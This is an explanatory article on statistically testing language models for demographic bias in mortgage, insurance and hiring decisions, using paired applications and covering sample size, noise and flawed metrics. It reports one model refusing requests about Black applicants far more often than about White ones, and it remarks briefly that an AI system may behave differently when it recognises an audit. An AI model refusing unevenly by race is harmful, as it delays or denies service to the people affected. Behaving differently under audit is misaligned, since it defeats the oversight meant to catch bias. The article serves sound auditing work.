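Suppose a bank runs 1,000 pairs, each with a minority version and a White version of the same application, and gets these results:

| | White version approved | White version denied |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority version approved** | 660 | 40 |
| **Minority version denied** | 70 | 230 |

The model denied 300 of the minority versions and 270 of the White ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether chance could explain a gap like this in paired data.

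In 890 pairs, both versions got the same answer. These pairs cannot show which version the model favours, so the bank sets them aside and looks at the other 110. If changing the applicant's race made no difference on average, each of these would be like the toss of a fair coin. The bank would expect about 55 in each cell, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{110}/2$, or about 5.2. The actual figure of 70 is 15 higher than expected, or nearly three standard deviations.

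McNemar's statistic is the square of that number of standard deviations. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which the model denied only the minority version and $c$ the number in which it denied only the White version, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(70-40)^2}{70+40}=\frac{900}{110}\approx 8.2.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce a value of 8.2 or more about four times in a thousand.

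Pairing matters here because the bank would probably have dismissed the gap if it had treated the same figures as two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants. With denial rates of 30 and 27 percent, chance would produce a gap that large about 14 percent of the time. The adverse impact ratio would not have indicated a problem either, since it is 700/730, or 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

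The bank should report $b$ and $c$ as well as the gap, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. The decision differed between the two versions of the file for 110 applicants, or 11 percent. If 55 decisions had changed in each direction, the gap and the statistic would both have been zero, even though just as many applicants would have received a different decision. Some of these differences may be random variation in the model's answers, which the bank can check by submitting identical files twice.

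### Race, names and cities in mortgage applications

Bowen and colleagues ran the most detailed paired test of lending so far. They selected 1,000 applications from 2022 out of the records that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers added scores of 640, 715 and 790. They made six versions of each application, one for each combination of score and stated race (Black or White), for a total of 6,000 test cases. In April 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer.

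GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for about 96 percent of the White versions and 87 percent of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect. The denial rate was roughly three times as high for the Black versions, although the adverse impact ratio was still 0.91. The model also suggested an interest rate 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

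The gaps were wider for weaker applications. For a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay around $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a White borrower with the same finances.

A comparison of two races cannot show whether the model penalises one or rewards the other. The August 2025 version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, addresses this with a third set of applications that do not mention race. Compared with these, calling the applicant Black lowered the approval rate by 7.7 points and calling the applicant White raised it by 0.8, so almost all of the gap came from a penalty on Black applicants. The rate fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic applicants and hardly changed for Asian applicants.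 In separate tests, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 1.6 points less often for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds, and the researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

They also ran the Black and White versions through seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, by between 0.07 and 0.47 percentage points. Five models also recommended approval significantly less often for Black applicants. The largest gap was in a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which approved 74 percent of White versions and 42 percent of Black ones. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, which left almost no room for a gap in approvals, so a bank that checked only their approvals would have missed the higher rates they suggested for Black applicants.

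Newer models were not reliably less biased. The 2023 version of GPT-4 showed no approval gap, while its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, showed the 8.5-point gap. When the researchers repeated the main experiment on GPT-4 Turbo three months later, the gap was 13.5 points.

Claude 3 Opus had a different problem. It answered nearly every request about a White applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant, even after as many as ten attempts. It sometimes explained that race should not be a factor in lending, a sound principle that it applied almost only to Black applicants. In a working system, these refusals might send Black applicants' files to a slower manual queue. Refusals can also distort a paired test, because a pair with a missing answer can't be compared, so the tester should count them as a separate result.

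All these figures come from prompts that state the applicant's race, which the researchers agree is unrealistic, so they repeated the experiment on GPT-4 Turbo with names instead. The model approved applications with distinctively Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with White names, and the interest rates it gave them were 0.10 percentage points higher. These gaps are only 15 and 29 percent as large as those for stated race, but they are statistically significant and a better guide to what might happen in a bank.

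Cities had a smaller effect still. For each state, the researchers compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents, among those with more than 50,000 people. The suggested interest rate was 0.06 points higher in the cities with the larger share, and the difference in approvals was not significant. But the average effect was bound to be small, because in some states the two cities had similar shares of Black residents. The shares were 1.2 and 0.6 percent in Montana, compared with 92 and 10 percent in Georgia.

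### Could the gap reflect real risk?

A lender might suspect that the model had picked up a true difference in repayment. To check this, Bowen and colleagues matched another 1,000 loans to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. These records include real credit scores and show which borrowers fell behind on their payments.

When the prompt didn't mention race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers on average. Differences in credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the house price accounted for nearly all of this gap. When the researchers added each borrower's true race to the prompt, the gap grew to 0.68 points, and 0.43 points remained after they adjusted for the same factors. Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, so the researchers conclude that the extra charge is unlikely to maximise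 profit.

The repayment figures are a weak basis for that conclusion. The estimated difference in delinquency is 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher. That range is wide given an overall delinquency rate of only about 10 percent. The sample also contains no refused applicants. In any case, US law forbids lenders from charging more because of race, whether or not race predicts default.

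It is also unclear how closely the model's approvals resembled a real lender's. In the 2024 version of the study, Bowen and colleagues reported that the model and the lenders agreed in 92.3 percent of cases. But lenders had approved 92 percent of the applications in the sample, so a model that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often. The model's suggested interest rates are more convincing, since they rose and fell with the rates that lenders charged.

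### Different reasons for the same refusal

Besides the decision, a refused applicant receives reasons, which in the United States usually correspond to standard categories called reason codes. The mortgage records use nine, including debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash and "other". *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared both the decisions and the codes.

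The researchers started with denied mortgage applications from 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five large states. For each one, they found a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area and made a second version of the application that placed the applicant there. This gave 8,373 pairs, with the applicant's finances identical in both versions. The prompt did not mention the applicant's race, but it did state the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which is a much more explicit clue to race than an address.

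The researchers ran the pairs through four open-weight models and analysed the results separately for 15 combinations of state and minority group. Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority version significantly more often in all 15, with an average gap of 12.0 percentage points. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the model denied 54.7 percent of the minority versions and 34.0 percent of the White ones. A version of the same model with extra training on financial text had significant gaps in 13 combinations and an average gap of 8.8 points across all 15. Qwen2.5-7B had significant gaps in 11 and an average gap of 4.1 points across all 15.

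Mistral-7B looked nearly fair by comparison, with an average gap of 0.6 points. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it denied 20.9 percent of each version, so an audit of its decisions there would have found no gap. Among pairs in which Mistral denied both versions, however, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the minority version and 2.6 for the White one. It cited "other" for 51 percent of these minority versions and 8 percent of the White ones. The model denied so few applications that those percentages are based on at most 78 pairs, but "other" was significantly more common for minority versions in 11 of the 15 combinations.

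The reason "Other" gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons, so a bank that passed this code on without explanation could also be in legal trouble.

Some of the specific reasons were also poorly founded. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for the minority version in 13 combinations, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. The financial version of Llama cited credit history for 53 percent of the minority versions from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 46 percent of the White ones. The prompt contained no information about credit history, so the model had no basis for citing it for either group.

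To see whether the models had learned the habits of real lenders, Agarwal and colleagues compared the models' codes with those on the original denials. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If the lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "other", the similarity is one third. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, which is poor agreement. For three of the models, agreement was slightly worse on the minority versions, even though those were the applications as the lender had seen them. Most of the extra reasons therefore did not come from the lender's assessment of that applicant.

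There are several grounds for caution about the size of these gaps:

- The models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a bank would more likely use a larger one.
- The prompts left out credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have leaned on the neighbourhood because they had little else to go on.
- The researchers used one prompt format for all four models instead of the format each had learned in training, which can affect how well a model follows instructions.
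- Every application was one that a lender had already refused. Bowen and colleagues found wider gaps among weaker applications, so a sample of all applicants might show narrower ones.
- The neighbourhood's income also changed slightly between versions, so race was not quite the only difference.

These problems affect the comparison of reasons less than the comparison of denial rates. A small model with a thin file may well give too much weight to a neighbourhood, but the Mistral result shows that explanations can be very unequal even when denial rates are equal. Any bank that lets a model draft reasons should therefore compare them between versions of the same application. Agarwal and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair, but this did not reliably help.

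### Gender in insurance claims

Insurers can run the same kind of test on claims. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues used 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the damage and details of the vehicle and its cover. They tested each claim with the gender field set to male, female, non-binary and not specified. They also varied whether the prompt included the claimant's name and whether it included a written account of the accident. Six models assessed how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay, for a total of 133,248 evaluations.

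The researchers made 432 comparisons, covering three outcomes, six models and every pairing of the four gender values. Nine showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Seven of those came from GPT-4o, one from its successor GPT-5 and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none. The only significant difference between men and women was in GPT-4o, which awarded men $128 more when the prompt gave the name but no account of the accident. No model treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt included both the name and the written account.

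Eight of the nine differences involve non-binary claimants or those who do not specify a gender, and Huang and colleagues conclude from this that bias is concentrated in these groups. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because four gender values make six possible pairs, and five of them include "non-binary" or "not specified". If the nine differences had fallen on pairs at random, seven or eight would have involved these groups. The advice to test every value that a form allows is still good, since an insurer that tests only men and women will miss differences that involve the other values.

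A bigger problem is that the study used only one name per group. Male claimants were all called James, female claimants Mary, non-binary claimants Alex, and claimants with no gender specified Taylor. GPT-4o awarded "not specified" claimants up to $288 more than others when the prompt included the name, but this pattern disappeared when the name was left out. The researchers suggest that the name acts as the main demographic cue. With one name per group, however, the study cannot rule out the simpler possibility that GPT-4o responded to the name Taylor. The two differences that appeared without names are better evidence of an effect of gender itself. GPT-4o awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.2 percent of non-binary claims eligible, against 89.4 percent of claims with no gender specified.

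The clearest lesson for an insurer is to test the prompt it actually uses. Five of the nine differences arose when the prompt included a name but no account of the accident, which could easily happen in a claims system that stores customer details but not accident descriptions. A test using only complete files would have found two of the nine differences.

### The layout of the file

Banks hold most applicant data in tables, and someone has to turn a table into text before a language model can read it. The text could be a list of labels and values ("age: 32, sex: female") or a sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested several such formats with ten open-weight models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They report that the format affected both the accuracy of predictions and the gap between men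 and women.

The researchers compared real men with real women, whose finances differ, so this was not a paired test. They measured gaps in approval rates among all applicants and among those with good outcomes. Such comparisons are unreliable with little data, and the three datasets had only 614 to 1,451 applicants, with a fifth of each available for testing. On the German data, a baseline program that guessed at random, taking no account of sex, had approval rates for men and women with good outcomes that differed by 38 points. The largest gap for any language model in the same set of results was 17 points. Chance could therefore explain most or all of the gender gaps the researchers found, and of the changes in those gaps between formats.

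Several models showed no gap because they gave every applicant the same answer, so a fairness result should always be reported with a measure of accuracy. With the default layout, none of the language models predicted outcomes as well as logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have used for decades.

The question about formats is still worth asking, and paired tests are a better way to answer it. A bank can run the same pairs through two or three layouts. If the gap between versions appears in one layout but not in another, the bank has found a problem it can easily reduce by switching layouts.

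### Why hiring tests can point the other way

Gaebler and colleagues altered applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district to suggest candidates of different races and sexes. The models gave slightly higher ratings to women and to candidates who were not White, the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues found in lending. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, the test covered 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, changed only names and pronouns, and found differences of a few percentage points. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, described the district as mostly White or left out the interview transcripts.

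The table sets the paired tests side by side.

| Test | What changed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, mortgages | Stated race | 8, from 2023 and 2024 | Fewer approvals for Black applicants in 5 models, higher interest rates in all 8 |
| Bowen and colleagues, mortgages | Name | GPT-4 Turbo | Same direction, much smaller |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mortgages | Minority share of the neighbourhood | 4 small open-weight models | More denials for minority versions in 3 models, more reasons in all 4 |
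| Huang and colleagues, vehicle claims | Gender field, with and without a name | 6, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 432 comparisons significant, in both directions |
| Gaebler and colleagues, teaching jobs | Name and pronouns | 11 | Slightly higher ratings for women and non-White candidates |

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases and may overshoot. That is plausible, but it cannot fully explain the preference. OpenAI and Anthropic also made most of the models that marked down Black mortgage applicants, so any correction must have worked differently in the two tasks. Perhaps developers paid more attention to hiring, where tests with names are well known. The text that models learn from may also differ, since school districts often say they want a diverse staff, while much writing about race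 and mortgages is about denials and defaults.

The way a test signals race probably also affects the result. Unlike a name, a line stating the applicant's race, placed between the debt ratio and the request for a decision, looks like something an underwriter is supposed to use. When Bowen and colleagues switched to names, most of the gap disappeared. The remaining gap still disadvantaged Black applicants, so the signal explains the size of the difference between lending and hiring better than its direction.

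Results vary even within hiring. Huang and colleagues cite an audit of five models on about 361,000 résumés that found a preference for women and a penalty for Black men. A test that varied only sex or only race could have missed that penalty, so a bank should test combinations of the two.

We can't tell from these studies why the direction of bias differs, because the tasks, signals and models all differed too. A cleaner experiment would put the same names into loan files and job applications and send both to the same model. Until someone does that, a bank should not treat a reassuring hiring result as evidence about its loans. A preference for women or minorities would still be a problem, because rating a man lower than a woman with an identical file looks like disparate treatment, just as the reverse would.

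### Tests of newer models

Published paired tests cover older models than the ones banks can now buy. The study by Bowen and colleagues covers models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest models in the insurance study date from 2025. A more recent experiment used MortarBench, a set of mortgage tasks from researchers at Columbia University and the mortgage technology company Tidalwave. The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* (2026) reports that the benchmark covered GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

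The researchers asked the models which deposits in an applicant's bank account "could be of foreign origin". Across three models, the answers included 13.3 percent of the deposits associated with English-language names and 77 percent of those associated with other names. The difference is far larger than any in the insurance study, although the question made such a difference likely. A model asked where money could have come from, with only a name to go on, will probably use the name. But a name like Nguyen or Kowalski does not make a payment foreign, and a lender who saw the deposit flagged might ask the applicant for more documents.

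The experiment shows why a bank should test the small preparatory tasks it gives to a model as well as the final recommendation, since a model might approve both versions of an application equally often and still send one group's files for extra checks. The experiment did not measure denials or interest rates, so it does not show that recent models would refuse these applicants.

### What a paired test cannot show

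A paired test checks for different treatment of otherwise identical files. It cannot detect disparate impact, because a neutral rule affects both versions of the file in the same way.

Suppose a bank tells its model to refuse anyone with a recent gap in employment, and 5 percent of male applicants and 25 percent of female applicants have one. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, so the paired test finds no difference. If the bank refuses no one else, it approves 95 percent of men and 75 percent of women. The adverse impact ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. The rule may or may not be justified, but the paired test would not reveal the disparity that raises that question.

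In the mortgage study, for example, GPT-4 Turbo suggested higher interest rates for Black borrowers on average even when the prompt said nothing about race, mainly because their credit scores were lower. No paired test on race could have revealed this, since both versions of a file have the same credit score. To find such effects, a bank has to compare outcomes across its actual applicants.

Some names also suggest a poorer family or less educated parents, so it is hard to tell whether a model is responding to race or class. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that names and cities may affect their results for reasons other than race. Their prompts stated the applicant's income and credit score, which should leave less for the model to infer, but class could still affect its output. A tester can partly separate race from class by using many names from each group, including White names that are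 common in poorer families. If the model penalizes those names as much as Black names, class is probably a large part of the explanation. The applicant gets a worse offer either way, but the distinction could matter in court, where a penalty on names that sound poor may look more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

Changing one detail can also make the effect look too small. A real letter usually contains several proxies for the same group, so if the tester changes only the name, the others still point to the original group. Changing all of them together would be more realistic, but the tester could not tell which proxy was responsible and might also alter something that a lender is entitled to consider. A bank can do both, using single changes to find the cause of a difference and combined changes to estimate how much it affects real customers.

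## How many tests are needed and when test results mislead

A bank has to decide how many cases to send the model before running any of these tests. With too few, it can easily miss a real gap and then file the result as evidence of fairness. Even a very large test can mislead if the bank runs it under different conditions from those in which it uses the model.

### Sample size with and without pairs

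The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size when that gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at a 5 percent significance level, which means they accept missing a real gap of that size one time in five and raising a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap.

Suppose a model approves about half of all applications, and the bank wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points between two groups. If it compares separate applicants, it needs this many in each group:

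$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' approval rates, and $\delta$ is the gap between them. The $z$ values, taken from the bell curve, are 1.96 for 5 percent significance and 0.84 for 80 percent power. The test needs about 4,400 applicants per group, or about 8,700 queries in total.

In a paired test, the number of pairs depends on $D$, the share of pairs in which the two versions of a file get different decisions:

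$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{D}+z_\beta\sqrt{D-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $D$ is 11 percent, as in the McNemar example above, the bank needs about 960 pairs, or 1,920 queries. (Medical researchers use this formula to plan comparisons of two tests on the same patients. One example is *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi.)

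Pairing requires fewer queries because most of the noise in the unpaired design comes from differences in applicants' finances. When a model approves half of all files, two unrelated applicants get different decisions about 50 percent of the time, whatever their race. Two versions of the same file get different decisions only 11 percent of the time. The required number of cases is roughly proportional to the share of differing decisions, so pairing reduces it to about 22 percent of the number needed without pairing.

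| Share of pairs that disagree | Pairs to detect a 1-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 430 | 150 |
| 11% | 8,600 | 960 | 340 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 1,700 | 630 |

The bank won't know $D$ in advance but can estimate it from a pilot of 100 or 200 pairs. Small gaps take many pairs to detect. At 11 percent disagreement, the bank would need about 5,100 pairs to reliably detect a gap of 1.3 points, the size Bowen and colleagues found when they signalled race through names.

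The bank should report a confidence interval with the gap. In the McNemar example, 1,000 pairs gave a gap of 3 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 5. The test established that a gap exists but left its size quite uncertain.

Showing that a model is fair takes a different calculation, because a test can miss a gap that exists. The bank should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval (usually 90 percent) lies within that margin. With a margin of 2 points and 11 percent disagreement, it needs about 2,400 pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing this check, even if the true gap is zero.

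### Answers that change when nothing else does

Some of that 11 percent may be random variation between runs. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran sixteen invented medical cases through a model ten times each, unchanged. The model's decision differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. The average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models.

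A bank might try to subtract this noise from its flip rate, the share of pairs with different decisions, but the arithmetic is treacherous. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the rates at which each version's decision changes between identical runs, and $\delta$ is the effect of the name on the chance of approval, the expected flip rate for a file is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f_A+f_B)+\delta^2.$$

The flip rate rises only with the square of the effect. If a name lowered every applicant's chance of approval by 3 percentage points, the flip rate would rise by less than a tenth of a point, too little to notice. McNemar's test can still find the gap because it uses the direction of the changes, and Bellibatlu and colleagues confirm that it remains valid with one run per version. But the bank has to run each version several times to detect effects that cancel out across files.

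Repeated runs also reduce noise, but new questions can reduce it more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 test questions, where averaging ten answers to each lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, using those queries on 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2. A bank with plenty of files should therefore test new ones instead of repeating runs. Repetition makes sense when suitable files are scarce, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the noise between runs is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

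### Reused files, small groups and many comparisons

Putting fifty pairs of names on twenty files produces a thousand pairs but only twenty sets of finances. An odd feature in one file affects fifty results. Treating the pairs as independent makes the interval too narrow, and Miller found that the correct standard error can be three times the naive one. Grouping the results by file when calculating the interval corrects this. Results also need to be grouped by name. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages all the results for each name or other entity before testing, so that two billion data points don't make every trivial difference statistically significant.

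Small minority groups are easier to study with paired tests than with records of real decisions, because the tester can put any name on any file. Small samples are still a problem when the test depends on something that nobody can swap convincingly, such as a letter in a rare language. With 100 such files and 11 percent disagreement, the bank can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more. Chhun and colleagues advise reporting this smallest detectable gap with the result, so that readers don't conclude that a model is fair when the test was too weak to detect a smaller gap.

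Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. A bank that tests 20 subgroups at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one, even if the model treats everyone equally. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25 percent in this case. That raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 3-point gap from 960 to about 1,800 per subgroup. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/m$, and flags that result and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5 percent, which is usually good enough for deciding where to investigate.

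A disparity measure can also mislead when it compares the spread across many groups with the difference between only two runs. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this error in an earlier draft, which divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two identical runs. The draft interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so comparing six values with two accounted for nearly all of the apparent disparity.

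Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used a more careful design in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using names to signal race and sex. They fixed their main test before collecting data. After they corrected for multiple testing across all 36 planned comparisons, none was significant. They also planted artificial gaps in some results to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to rule out zero.

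This is encouraging for newer models, but the test was too narrow to show that a bank's own system is unbiased. Each field had only 12 basic files, the prompts were minimal, and names were the only signal.

### Choosing the next query by what it would teach

Everything so far assumes that the tester picks cases in advance, but in active auditing the tester picks each batch based on the earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for black-box language models called the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA).

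BAFA estimates the difference between two groups in AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For a lender, that would be the chance that someone who repaid scored higher than someone who defaulted. The auditor needs a pool of cases with known groups and outcomes, and proceeds as follows:

1. Query the black-box model on a small starting sample that covers each group.
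2. Train two small language models to imitate the scores received so far, within a set tolerance. Train one to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Take the two resulting gaps as the upper and lower bounds. If they are close enough together, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, find the unqueried cases on which the two imitations disagree most, query the black-box model on those, and return to step 2.

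Cases on which the imitations agree would teach the auditor little, so BAFA doesn't spend queries on them.

Hartmann and colleagues tried this on a hate-speech filter they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini guessing people's occupations from short biographies. They compared two versions of BAFA against stratified sampling, which draws at random from each part of the pool, and power sampling, which uses a sample-size calculation. They also tested parts of BAFA separately. The table gives the average number of queries each method needed to bring its error below 0.02 or 0.05.

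| Method | Hate speech, 0.02 | Hate speech, 0.05 | Biographies, 0.02 | Biographies, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA, choosing by disagreement | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| BAFA, choosing by Bayesian optimisation | 256 | 132 | 356 | 180 |
| Bounds with a stratified sample | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 1,204 | 356 | 772 | 100 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
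| Power sampling | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

The headline saving of 41 times (144 queries against 5,956) comes from the filter with the planted bias, while the saving for the commercial model was about five times. The last column matters less than it seems, because the true gap in the biographies was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate that is off by 0.05 is useless. BAFA also did worse than simple sampling for the first 100 or so queries on GPT-4.1-mini, probably because the small imitations did not resemble the model closely.

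The researchers could tell when the error fell below the target because they knew the true gap. A bank would have to rely on the bounds, which contained the true gap over 95 percent of the time for the filter but less often for GPT-4.1-mini.

I would expect most banks to do better with ordinary paired tests if queries were the only cost. Morla and colleagues say running their whole benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model.

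Active auditing is more useful when the number of queries is limited, for example because a person has to read every summary or the developer caps requests. But it takes a lot of computing because the auditor retrains the two imitations in every round.

### Models that pass a fairness test and still discriminate

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows through four experiments that a precise measurement is no help if it measures the wrong thing. The first experiment resembles a bank's use of summaries.

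Researchers generated 250 résumés for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, with typical White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small models summarised them. The researchers scored each summary with ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference text's wording a summary reproduces. Each model's scores were about the same for all four groups, and Llama-2-7B had the best average, so a company could have chosen it and reported that it was fair. Another language model then acted as the hiring manager. It invited White candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones when it used Llama-2-7B's summaries. The largest gap was under 2 points when it used Gemma-2-2B's.

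The gap shrank considerably when Llama-2-7B summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards. The gap therefore came mainly from the summaries, not the simulated manager. In one pair of summaries from a different model, the one for "Diego Hernandez" had a higher ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris", but it was shorter and less positive, and Hernandez got no interview.

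With 250 résumés, a gap of 5 points is near the limit of what a paired test can reliably detect, and no human manager took part. But the ROUGE test is flawed whatever the size of the gap, because overlap with a reference text is a poor measure of whether a summary makes someone want to meet the candidate. Zollo and colleagues suggest comparing tone, length and mentions of qualities relevant to the job. Gemma-2-2B also looked fairer on these measures. A bank that counts which facts each summary mentions could also check what its own underwriters decide when they read each of the two sets of summaries.

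The second experiment concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 provocative questions about women for four chatbots. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B gave offensive answers most readily, but on Mistral-7B's questions alone it looked like the fairest of the four. A company that happened to use only Mistral-7B to write its questions would have picked the worst chatbot in good faith. A company that wanted a flattering result could have tried different question-writing models until it got one.

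### Wording, conversations and settings

Ordinary rewording can change results too. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put five equivalent versions of a question to eight models and found that 17.1 percent of the answers changed at least once. Some of this was noise, because three identical requests changed 6.3 percent of answers, compared with an average of 10.5 percent for three different wordings.

Rewording a prompt may not change the gap between groups, which is what a paired test measures. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring study, one rewording at first seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but a scheduling mistake had put Black names on weaker applications. After they corrected for this, the effect was 0.01 points. They tested only two rewordings, and only in hiring, so a bank should still run its pairs through several versions of its prompt.

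Testing more files does not make up for testing only one prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that ordinary confidence intervals leave out the variation due to the choice of prompt, and that this variation does not shrink as the number of cases grows. It also cites a study in which a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of significant results by choosing a suitable model and prompt. The bank can guard against this by choosing its prompts before it sees any results and keeping a record of every version it runs.

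Single-question tests can also mislead when a model will be used in longer conversations. In their third experiment, Zollo and colleagues asked chatbots offensive questions about gay people, either alone or after one, three or five harmless exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than Gemma-2-2B on single questions but more discriminatory in conversation. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) has since introduced a multi-turn test of social bias. If underwriters ask a model follow-up questions about a file, the bank should test whole sessions of typical length, using the same questions for both versions of the file.

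The fourth experiment varied Stable Diffusion 3's guidance scale, which controls how freely the image generator departs from familiar images. Pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women were about equally sexualised at a setting of 3, but at 7 and above, those of Latina women were far more sexualised than the rest.

The corresponding setting in a language model is temperature, which controls randomness. Testers often set it to zero for stable answers, but Miller advises against this unless the model will run at zero in use. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. This can hide a gap, as in the earlier example of output probabilities, or exaggerate one. If changing a name lowers the chance of approval from 52 to 48 percent, the model will always approve the application with the first name and always deny it with the second. High temperatures can also hide bias.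 *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested models on court cases, found fewer significant biases at higher temperatures.

Testers may not be able to set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the temperature setting when users reach it through Amazon's Bedrock service. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a hosted model's answers still varied at that setting.

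A system that recognises an audit may also behave differently in it than it does in ordinary use.

### Using one language model to judge another

Reading 2,000 pairs of summaries is tedious, so testers often have a second language model judge them. Chhun and colleagues consider this method ill-suited to assessing bias. The second model may share the first model's biases or have others of its own, and they argue that deciding what counts as discrimination requires judging context, which cannot be fully automated.

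Several studies report good agreement between such judges and people. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with a human on 98.8 percent of 720 answers when deciding which group, if any, each one favoured. The human was one of the study's authors and knew its hypotheses, though not the judge's labels. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that a judge agreed with two human readers nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement with the majority of human readers was lower in *DyMT-ESB*, at 79 percent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions could change its verdicts.

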